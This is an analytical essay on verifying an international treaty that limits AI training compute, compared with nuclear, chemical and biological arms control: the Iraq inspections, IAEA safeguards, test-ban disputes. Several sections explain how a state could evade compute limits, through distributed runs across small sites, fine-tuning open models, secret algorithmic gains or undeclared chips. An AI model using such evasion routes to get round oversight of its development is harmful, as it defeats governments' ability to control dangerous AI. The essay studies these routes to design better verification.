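| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and biology since 1953: no treaty, or one without verification |

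The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone". A technology can move out of it or into it. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so the United States could tell them apart by satellite. Spacecraft moved into the dead zone, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

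The two variables don't explain why chemical and biological weapons are verified differently. Vaynman and Volpe score both technologies as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to distinguish. Yet they put only biology in the dead zone, and only the chemical convention has inspectors. One reason may be quantity, since inspectors could weigh Syria's 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, while a biological programme can restart from a vial.

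Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because any sign that a system is military would be buried in its code, and showing that code to a rival would reveal secrets about many other things. They suggest that states restrict observable behaviour instead of possession, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 does by banning the use of biological weapons in war. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence could not accept that delay.

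Their conclusion doesn't settle whether states can verify limits on training, because it concerns military uses of AI and their data leave out components such as microprocessors. Daley places the computing behind the most advanced AI between missiles and biology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial plant, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products and intelligence agencies at once. AI development as a whole seems to cover the full range, from a training run on 50,000 chips, which has much in common with a missile field, to a better algorithm, which has more in common with a vial.

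### AI work that resembles biology

Research on algorithms can make a model more capable without any extra chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single idea can bring more than a year's gain. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress. Such an idea fits in a short document, and its inventors may give no warning.

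Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on much less data than its makers used. A secret project could start from a model that anyone can download. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, which is above the limit of 10^24 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Fine-tuning one of them with another 10^22 operations would take about a week on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would allow outside monitored facilities.

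A developer can also get better results from a model by giving it more computation at inference. If a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer, 300 independent attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one solution. This involves no training, so a sensor like Kimpson's would correctly register permitted work. Daley concludes that a limit on training compute restricts a warning sign of capability rather than capability itself.

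Spreading a run over many small sites can make a breach harder to detect. If 100 sites each had 16 H100s and worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, they would reach 10^24 operations in about a week. Each site would have performed 10^22, the most that the draft allows without a report. An inspector at any one site would find that both the number of chips and the amount of computation were legal. The evidence of a breach would be in the data passing between sites, and Daley notes that the sites could belong to different companies or be in different countries.

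AI systems that do AI research can add to all these difficulties. They could find more efficient algorithms quickly enough to make up for a limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues therefore want to halt training before such systems exist, because inspectors would otherwise have to control inference too, which would be more intrusive. However, automated research might be easier to verify than human research in one respect, because it runs on chips and so would leave logs on a declared site that inspectors could sample, while human thinking leaves no logs.

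### A fixed limit after six years

Suppose governments want to prevent a dangerous system that would take 10^27 operations to train today. They ban all runs above 10^24, a thousand times less. If efficiency doubles every T years, the compute needed after t years is:

C = 10^27 × 2^(−t/T)

If training a system takes a thousand times more computation than the limit allows, about ten doublings in training efficiency would bring it within the limit. That would take about ten years if efficiency doubled every year, or 6.3 years if it tripled every year. A state could then train the system legally, and inspectors would correctly report that it was complying.

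A secret project gets easier to hide long before that. The next table assumes the threefold trend, a run that lasts one year, and the satellite detection limits of Koopmanschap and Barten:

| Years after signing | Operations needed | H100 equivalents needed | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 32,000 | Mostly works |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 11,000 | Mostly works |
| 3 | 4 × 10^25 | 1,200 | Much harder |
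| 5 | 4 × 10^24 | 130 | Infeasible |
| 6.3 | 10^24 | 32 | Infeasible, and the run is legal |

In the first year, the verifier has to show that no large data centre is missing from the register, but by the fifth year it has to show that no prohibited development is taking place on even a few racks of hardware.

Progress can also be faster than the trend. One extra idea as valuable as the transformer would make the run legal nearly two years sooner. If efficiency doubled twice as often as in the table, the 6.3 years would fall to about three.

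### Lowering the limit

Negotiators could lower the limit as efficiency improves. To keep pace with the threefold trend, they would have to cut it by two thirds every year. The registration threshold for clusters would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about one after two and a half years.

Scher and colleagues recognize that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. A falling limit would also outlaw more harmless work each year.

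The verifier would also need to know how fast efficiency was actually improving. Published research gives an estimate, but a state that had found its own 7.2-fold improvement would have no reason to disclose it. If the state kept the improvement secret, the limit would be 7.2 times too high for that state.

### Banning the research and questioning the researchers

Scher and colleagues want to slow the trend itself by banning research that advances general AI. They say such a ban would normally be a bad idea but is necessary here. To check compliance, they would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblower programmes. They think it is feasible partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

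Suppose there are 10,000 such people on a list, 20 of them work on a secret project, and inspectors interview 500 a year at random. The chance of picking at least one of the 20 is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If an interviewer recognises a lie only half the time, the chance of catching the project falls to about 40% a year, which is useful because a research programme may last for years. But the calculation assumes that the 20 people are on the list, and a government could leave them off or train new people. It also assumes that they slip up independently, but a government could coach them all for the same questions.

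As in biology, the purpose of research can be hard to establish. The draft would still allow AI for specific uses such as self-driving cars, but an engineer who finds a way to train a driving system with half the compute may have found a way to do the same for a general model. Even if she describes her work honestly, an interviewer may still be unsure whether it broke the ban.

Whistleblowers can settle such doubts because they may know what the work is for. Western governments learned more from Pasechnik than from the visits of 1991, but he had to flee his country first. National laws would do little to protect someone whose own government was running the secret project. Promising asylum to the informant and their family might do more.

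### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes "total research transparency", the opposite of a research ban enforced by interviews. Everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run any experiment that a company's researchers can run. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret.

An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that verifying whether companies follow an agreed practice would be almost trivial if outsiders could simply look at what the companies were doing. The employee adds that rules could be less exact, because rival researchers would notice when a company broke the spirit of one. At present METR has to justify each question before putting it to a company, so it can ask about known dangers but has little chance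 of discovering unknown ones.

The same post acknowledges that the proposal would be very hard to carry out. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR employee expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. Publication would also help any team that had hidden chips.

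Openness does solve one problem with a falling limit, which is knowing where to set it. If the best known methods are public, negotiators can work out how much compute a dangerous system would take, although they would still miss any methods a secret team had discovered.

If laboratories published their research methods, inspectors could cross-check the declared ones. If a company's model performs better than others can achieve with its published methods, the company has probably left something out. A careful government would avoid this check by using its secret methods only on undeclared chips, so inspectors would still need a good account of the hardware even if the declared laboratories were completely open.

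## Who has to prove it, and who loses if doubt remains

An inspection can end inconclusively if the inspectors find no forbidden data centre, the state does not show that there is none, and nobody can think of another test that both sides would accept. Somebody then has to decide how to treat the state, and the rule for that decision may matter more than the inspectors' instruments.

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally bears both. A taxpayer who claims a business expense also bears both, because he is the one with the receipts. But the two burdens can fall on different parties. In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over its internal records, yet the person suing it still loses if those records are inconclusive.

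Suppose a state's register of AI chips is 5,000 short, and its scrapyard records explain 4,000 of the missing chips. The outcome would then depend on the agreement. It could require the state to hand over those records but still treat it as innocent of hiding the other 1,000, or it could treat the 1,000 as a breach unless the state explains them.

### Nuclear safeguards: failing to rule it out is enough

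States without nuclear weapons accept safeguards under a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under paragraph 19, the agency's board of governors may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot confirm that nobody has diverted the state's nuclear material to weapons, so inspectors don't have to prove a diversion. According to an early IAEA guide, the agency would report such a case as it would a suspected violation, even if a purely technical problem had prevented confirmation.

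In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) traces the clause to negotiators who doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion. Inspectors were unlikely to find a finished bomb, so a rule that required proof would have protected nearly every state that cheated. For the same reason, the text defines the inspectors' goal as detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown".

The state gets some protection in return. Before the board reports a state under paragraph 19, it has to consider how much assurance the inspections have already given, and offer the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the board. Carlson adds that the board can't assume the purpose is a weapon just because it's unknown. He applies the usual standard in international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities, under which diversion has to be more likely than not. If a state ignores its chance to explain,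 the case against it gets stronger.

Carlson argues that if inspectors discover something a state failed to declare, they should start by presuming that the omission may be part of a diversion, and the state has to satisfy them that it isn't. States sometimes succeed. In 2004 the board considered South Korea's failure to declare nuclear work, and in the following years it considered Egypt's. It called both breaches serious but found neither state non-compliant. Carlson attributes both cases to problems such as poor training and weak regulators. Between 1991 and 2011 the board found six other states non-compliant: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

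The board can also raise the pressure in stages. In June 2022 it called on Iran to help settle questions about undeclared nuclear material. In November, after the agency's director general reported no progress, the board declared Iranian action "essential and urgent" (IAEA, 2023). That phrase comes from paragraph 18, which lets the board demand specific steps. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran non-compliant.

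Paragraph 19 therefore puts the risk of inconclusive evidence on the inspected state, but the state automatically loses only its good standing. The Security Council decides whether there are further consequences, and any of its five permanent members can veto a penalty.

### What happens when a council cannot agree

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the inspected state a right and an obligation to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". If the state closes part of a site, it has to try to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts. So the state has to produce evidence, but the convention's council judges whether a violation occurred, and Article IX does not require it to find against a state that tried and failed to demonstrate compliance.

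The voting rule determines whether inspectors go in the first place. Stopping a challenge inspection takes 31 of the council's 41 votes, so 11 members can let one proceed by abstaining. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The test-ban treaty requires votes in favour, so 22 abstentions out of 51 are enough to prevent an inspection, and an undecided member helps the accused instead of the accuser.

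The test-ban treaty also requires more of the accuser. A request for an inspection must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information from a state's own lawful monitoring, or both (CTBTO, 2023), so a rumour or a defector's story would not be enough. If the council considers a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The chemical convention mentions only the possibility of making an abusive accuser pay some of the costs.

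These rules suit nuclear tests, because an explosion large enough to matter usually shakes the ground, which gives the accuser evidence. They would work poorly for banned AI research, because a government might learn of it only from an informant, and under the test-ban rule it could not use that information to get an inspection.

Under the test-ban treaty, the accuser needs a strong case to start an inspection, but once inspectors are on the ground, the burden shifts to the accused state, which must make a strong case to stop it. The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all council members votes to end it.

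### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed and to bear the consequences if doubt remained. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and it had to surrender them for destruction under international supervision. Other countries could not freely buy its oil until the council agreed that it had done everything required, so a stalemate between Iraq and the inspectors left the sanctions in place.

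Iraq declared part of its chemical weapons and missiles and denied having any biological weapons. That summer, as inspectors uncovered its nuclear programme, Iraqi officials secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared. They blew up missiles and bombs, poured away germs and toxins, and kept few usable records. Doing this without supervision broke the resolution and destroyed the best evidence that the weapons were gone.

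In March 1992 Iraq admitted destroying undeclared missiles and chemical weapons. Inspectors then tried to reconstruct the totals by digging up fragments and drawing up material balances of what Iraq had bought, made, used and destroyed. This worked well for missiles, and by 1997 they had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds the Soviet Union had supplied.

Inspectors exposed Iraq's lie about biological weapons by comparing what it had imported with what they could account for. In 1988 Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, and inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing amount would have lasted them 85 years. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made germs for weapons, but denied having filled any weapons with them. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein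 Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents on Kamel's chicken farm.

Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons. As far as anyone now knows, this was essentially true. But Iraq had just shown that a gap in its accounts could conceal a real programme, and the inspectors could not confirm Kamel's statement because the necessary records did not exist. They left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed it for four days, and no UN weapons inspectors with full powers worked there for almost four years.

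In November 2002, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq already in material breach and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further breach. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages, which contained little new evidence on the gaps that were already known. A truthful statement that it had no weapons left was hard to distinguish from an omission.

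Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the new inspectors, described one of the gaps in January 2003. Iraq had said that its air force used 19,500 chemical bombs during its war with Iran, but the figure in an air force document was 13,000. (An inspector had found the document in 1998, but Iraqi officials took it back and did not hand it over until late 2002.) The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

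In February Blix told the Security Council that the 1,000 tonnes were unaccounted for, meaning that the records didn't show what had happened to them, but that "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." If they existed, Iraq should hand them over, and if they didn't, it should present credible evidence of that. Blix left both burdens on Iraq without treating its failure to meet them as proof of hidden weapons.

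Blix's inspectors visited 411 sites in less than four months. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began to destroy the missiles. On 7 March he said that verifying the remaining tasks would take months, rather than weeks or years. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March.

Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, recalls that it quickly became evident that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for more than a year and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production, though Saddam hoped to resume it after sanctions ended.

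Between 2004 and 2011, American troops found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs that Iraq had made before 1991, many of them corroded. These were leftovers, not the arsenal that governments had described. Still, a declaration that Iraq had no chemical weapons would have been false, even if its government had been trying to tell the truth.

### How analysts came to require proof of innocence

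A presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, reported in 2005 on the American intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. It accepted that suspicion was a reasonable place to start, since Iraq had made and used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and failed to account for old stocks. But it criticised analysts for letting this suspicion harden into a presumption, so that they required proof that Iraq had no weapons programmes instead of looking for proof that it did.

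Nuclear analysts at the CIA told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to the opposite conclusion. Few such sources exist in any dictatorship. When satellite images contradicted an informant's story about mobile germ factories, other analysts attributed the contradiction to Iraqi deception.

Under Bayes' rule, if finding prohibited work would raise an analyst's estimate that a state is cheating, an empty search has to lower it. An analyst who treats a find as evidence of guilt and an empty search as evidence of skilful hiding breaks this rule, and can only become more suspicious. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so it was right to give the empty searches there less weight, but a mistake to give them none or to count them against Iraq.

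The official estimate of October 2002 put Iraq's stock of chemical agents at between 100 and 500 tonnes. The commission found that analysts had based this figure largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its capacity to produce more, and that the estimate did not make this clear. Analysts had assumed that unaccounted-for agents existed, an inference Blix warned against a few months later.

They also said that Iraq had added much of the stock in the previous year. They based this on images of vehicles at ammunition depots, but later reviewers judged that the vehicles were doing routine military work. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, and analysts who didn't know how much coverage had increased mistook some of the effect of having more photographs for a rise in activity.

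The informant's false story about biological weapons then contributed to a mistake about chemical weapons. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to think Iraq had little left, but the story changed their minds. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

Dawn's *How proof became a burden* (2004) also blames the way officials framed the question, but it goes too far in saying they had not "a scrap of evidence". The gaps were evidence, though weak, because a state that had secretly destroyed its weapons would leave much the same gaps as one that had kept them.

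The commission noted that American policy put the burden of proof on Iraq, but it wanted the intelligence agencies to be more neutral. This distinction matters for any agreement. A government may reasonably keep sanctions on a state that cannot clear itself, but that is a decision about who should bear the risk of a mistake, and it doesn't make the weapons any more likely to exist.

### Why Iraq did not clear itself

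Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that continued denial kept the sanctions on Iraq in place, but that new admissions also made their removal unlikely, because they showed that Iraq's earlier declarations had been false. American policy gave Iraq even less reason to confess. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. A state that expects sanctions to continue even if it complies gains little from proving its innocence, even if it can.

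Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials, who carried out his orders but had interests and information of their own. Braut-Hegghammer calls this a principal-agent problem and, in a talk based on new Iraqi sources, describes arguments inside the state over what to disclose and what to deny. The inspectors were asking the government for information that its own employees were hiding from it. Iraqi scientists later told American investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had never admitted it because they feared his reaction.

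Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist, puts more weight on regime security. The agencies that protected Saddam from coups had also helped to hide his weapons, so investigating the concealment meant investigating his bodyguards too. Iraqi officials suspected, with some reason, that the inspectors were spying. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. A dictator with no hidden weapons would therefore still have had a motive to block inspectors at a palace gate, even though doing so looked like proof that he had them.

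The Robb-Silberman commission, drawing on the Iraq Survey Group, added that Saddam wanted to look strong at home and abroad, above all to Iran. These explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. Inspectors could promise relief for full disclosure, protect scientists who admit mistakes, and avoid ties to national spy agencies, but none of this would help with a leader who wants to keep his neighbours unsure. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, go further, judging that Iraqi openness was unlikely from the start because Saddam had lost the war but kept power.

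The same study points out that the last head of the first UN inspectorate stressed Iraq's non-compliance, Blix did so less strongly, and the head of the IAEA emphasised compliance. Koch and colleagues can't tell whether the three held Iraq to different standards or whether Iraq had simply been more open about its nuclear work. Even when a rule puts the burden of proof on the state, somebody still has to judge when the state has met it.

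### Which side should carry the burden

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the inspected state is that it holds the records and controls access to its sites. An inspectorate can't subpoena a foreign ministry. If the accuser lost every inconclusive case, a state could win by keeping cases inconclusive, for instance by shredding its files or refusing visas to inspectors. A state that knows it will have to account for something also has a reason to keep good records from the start, as South Africa's enrichment plant did.

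But an innocent state may have no proof to give. It may have lost the records, or the inspectors may want to see something it has a lawful reason to hide. A rival could also exploit the rule by making repeated accusations, each obliging the state to open another building. And the people harmed may not be the ones who failed to produce the evidence. Ordinary Iraqis suffered most from nearly 13 years of sanctions.

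How often innocent states fail to clear themselves matters a great deal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states are cheating and that 90 of them cannot clear themselves when challenged. The table shows what happens if every state that fails to clear itself loses:

| Share of honest states that cannot clear themselves | Honest states that lose | Cheats that lose | Share of losers that are cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
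| 30% | 270 | 90 | 25% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 91% |

The rule punishes three honest states for every cheat in the top row, while nearly all the states it punishes in the bottom row are cheats. The other ten cheats escape in every row because they clear themselves. If the accuser lost the inconclusive cases instead, no honest state would be punished, but all 100 cheats would escape.

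The case for requiring states to prove their compliance is strongest where honest states can easily keep proof and knew in advance that they would need it. It is much weaker for events that happened before anyone had agreed on which records to keep, and for claims such as "none of our citizens is doing this research", which no state has the records to prove. An agreement can set different rules for these cases.

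The penalty can vary too. Refusing a permit on inconclusive evidence does limited harm if the state is innocent, but bombing a building on the same evidence may kill people when there was no violation. Koch and colleagues also show that a rule that doubt counts against the state with the burden of proof has little effect if nobody wants to enforce it. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared more about breaking the agreement than the others did about upholding it. Several Security Council members wanted normal relations with Iraq after a few years, whatever its accounts showed.

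### When some of the chips cannot be found

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese governments would start out unable to account for every chip, even if both were honest. Scher's team thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. The Chinese government may not know where all of these are, since the buyers had good reason to keep quiet. Chips that American or Chinese companies scrapped before the agreement would also have no certificate of destruction.

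The draft requires each state to ensure that every cluster above the 16-chip threshold is in a declared facility. This is a duty to achieve a result, so an undeclared warehouse with 17 H100s would put the state in breach even if the government didn't know about it. For smaller groups of chips, the state only has to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and prevent people from combining them. Missing chips therefore don't prove a violation, since even 50,000 of them could in principle be held lawfully in 3,125 separate groups of 16.

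Several clauses place the burden of proof on the state where the state can easily meet it. A developer who wants to train a model using more than 10^22 operations needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who can refuse if they don't get enough access to the data. If they refuse wrongly, an innocent developer loses a training run.

The draft requires certificates for destroyed chips, which would give states the record that Iraq lacked. But Resolution 687 also required supervised destruction, and Iraq ignored that requirement because admitting to the weapons seemed more dangerous than secretly destroying them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments pay owners who bring in their chips, including broken ones. An amnesty for smuggled chips would probably also help, by making it less dangerous to admit having them.

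Another clause in the draft assumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. Like "purposes unknown" in the nuclear text, this means the accuser does not have to prove the developer's intent. The accuser still has to show that the development took place.

That could be difficult, because the draft's rule on challenge inspections favours the accused far more than the rules in the existing treaties do:

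| Agreement | If the council can't agree | Votes needed to change that | Can the accused state block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 against | No |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | No inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | No |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No inspection | Every council member in favour | Yes, if it sits on the council |

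The draft's council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, although these two countries most need to check each other. The inspected state would also have to approve the members of the inspection team. Barring the inspected state from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would remove the council veto, but perhaps neither country would then sign.

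If the council approved, the state would have to grant access within 24 hours, compared with five days under the chemical convention. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. This would probably stop anyone from driving away with a rack of chips, but not from sending a model out over a cable. No state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

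Under the draft, a member that failed to get an inspection could still take "protective actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Any member could do so on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. Such action must be necessary and proportionate, and normally comes only after measures such as sanctions. But the state that acts would judge the evidence first, and the council would review the action afterwards. Because the council's decisions require consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

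The draft doesn't define credible evidence, so a government could argue that 50,000 missing chips and a vetoed inspection are enough, even though both could occur in an honest state. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for protective action. By then Iraq had been without the disputed chemical and biological stockpiles for about seven years, and Koch and colleagues judge the bombing counterproductive.

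Negotiators could reduce this danger by specifying which responses a gap in the register permits. It could justify more inspections, or a demand that the state hand over some of its hardware, which the draft already lists among its remedies. For example, a state that couldn't find 20,000 chips might have to switch off 20,000 of its registered ones until it found them. This would harm an honest state, but far less than an air strike would. It would not deter a government that valued 20,000 secret chips much more than 20,000 monitored ones. Negotiators could allow the use of force only if, in addition to the missing chips, there was some positive sign of a forbidden project, such as an unexplained power supply or an engineer's testimony.

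The draft's strictest requirements apply to a state that wants to leave. Such a state must give 12 months' notice and help the others certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after leaving. To do this, it must give up or disable every covered cluster and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It would then be claiming that it could not develop dangerous AI in the future, as well as that it is not doing so now. If the others still doubted it, they could take protective action against it as a non-member, again if they had credible evidence.

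## How much assurance is enough

No inspection system can prove that a state has no secret weapons, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. Since the 1980s, the usual American test has been whether the United States would detect a significant violation early enough to respond.

### Effective verification

In the 1970s American officials asked whether verification was "adequate". The Reagan administration asked whether it was "effective", which in practice meant relying more on inspectors and less on satellites alone (Dewey, *The Verification Issue*, 1987). Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set out the new standard in a speech on 15 December 1987, a week after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI STATEMENT BEFORE THE SENATE SELECT COMMITTEE ON INTELLIGENCE* (1988). Nitze wanted to be sure that the Soviet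 Union had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect any such violation in time to respond.

Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union could hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But he argued that hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviet army could not test them, train crews or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. The following month he told the Senate that a secret force would become steadily less reliable, as Belcher reported in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (1988). William Colby, a former director of the CIA, agreed that the Soviet Union could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force", according to the Los Angeles Times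 (1988).

Critics questioned how many missiles might be missing. The Soviet Union had declared 650 SS-20s, the main missile the treaty banned, and Senator Jesse Helms said that Defense Intelligence Agency data allowed for up to 300 more. George Shultz, the secretary of state, accepted the Soviet number. According to a newspaper report in the CIA file, which cites unnamed sources, the defence secretary asked the agency's director to lower the estimate. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so 300 would have carried 900. Nitze based his case on the missiles deteriorating, not on 900 warheads being too few to matter.

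Whether detection comes early enough depends on a simple comparison:

time to detect + time to respond < time the violator needs to benefit

Suppose a state needs 12 months to finish a forbidden project, and the other parties need four months to agree on a response and carry it out. Inspectors then have less than eight months to find the project. They would have much longer to find a hidden missile force that loses value every year.

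### Three inspections or seven

Governments had argued about acceptable doubt long before Nitze's speech. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. These visits would also give the other side a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from technical experts. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

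We can estimate how much four extra visits might have helped. Suppose 50 tremors a year remain unexplained and five are secret tests. Three visits to randomly chosen sites have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits have a 55% chance. If there is only one test, the chances fall to 6% and 14%. Real inspectors would do better because they would visit the most suspicious sites, but even seven visits would not have brought them close to certainty.

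The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have required inspectors. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

### Muffled explosions and the politics of adequacy

Part of the dispute was about whether a state could muffle an underground explosion. In a technique called decoupling, the state sets off the bomb in the middle of a large cavity, so that much of its energy never passes into the surrounding rock, as the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis explained to Michigan Public (2026). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that the largest reduction on record was by a factor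 of 70, in a salt dome, and gave a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock.

A state that wanted to use decoupling would have to find suitable rock, dig the cavity without anyone noticing and stop radioactive gas from leaking out. Opponents of a test ban could assume that the state would manage all this and conclude that the ban was unverifiable. Supporters could stress how difficult the concealment would be and how much the state would lose if caught.

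The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley summarises, argues that technical evidence narrows such disputes but does not settle them. Seismologists can estimate how large an explosion could go undetected, but whether a country can tolerate explosions of that size is a political choice. People who dislike an agreement for other reasons can therefore always ask for more certainty, and the doubts they raise may be genuine.

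The comprehensive ban of 1996 gave critics more to object to, because it covers every nuclear explosion, however small. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1999) urged the US Senate to reject the treaty because small underground tests are very hard to detect. Spring thought an elaborate monitoring system could even do harm, since people would assume that nobody was cheating if it found nothing. The Senate voted against the treaty six days later. Spring's warning is sound for tests too small for the system to identify, but not for larger ones, since the system has detected all six tests that North Korea has declared.

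### The tremors of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a U.S. under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test of this kind on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026).

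Robert Floyd replied the same day for the CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring stations. He said the stations can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question.

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor, and that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Floyd then said that the CTBTO had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The two replies are compatible because the stations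 can record tremors that are too weak for analysts to identify.

Osugi reports in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, estimated the events at the equivalent of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. If they came from a decoupled explosion in rock, which would weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be between 60 and 600 tonnes. That fits the American account, but a small earthquake would also fit the data. NORSAR found the strong compressional waves that explosions usually produce, but cautioned that natural earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

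Other evidence has not settled the matter. Osugi notes that the CTBTO's coordinates are more than 100 km from the test site, although NORSAR thought the location uncertain. Osugi also notes that nobody had announced finding radioactive traces. *Satellite imagery analysis*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, found nothing conclusive at the site. The United States may have intelligence that it has not released.

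Both governments have claimed more than the public evidence supports. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first reply to rebut the accusation, but Floyd had ruled out only an explosion large enough for the system to identify. Yeaw was nearly certain that there had been an explosion, while NORSAR considered two explanations possible.

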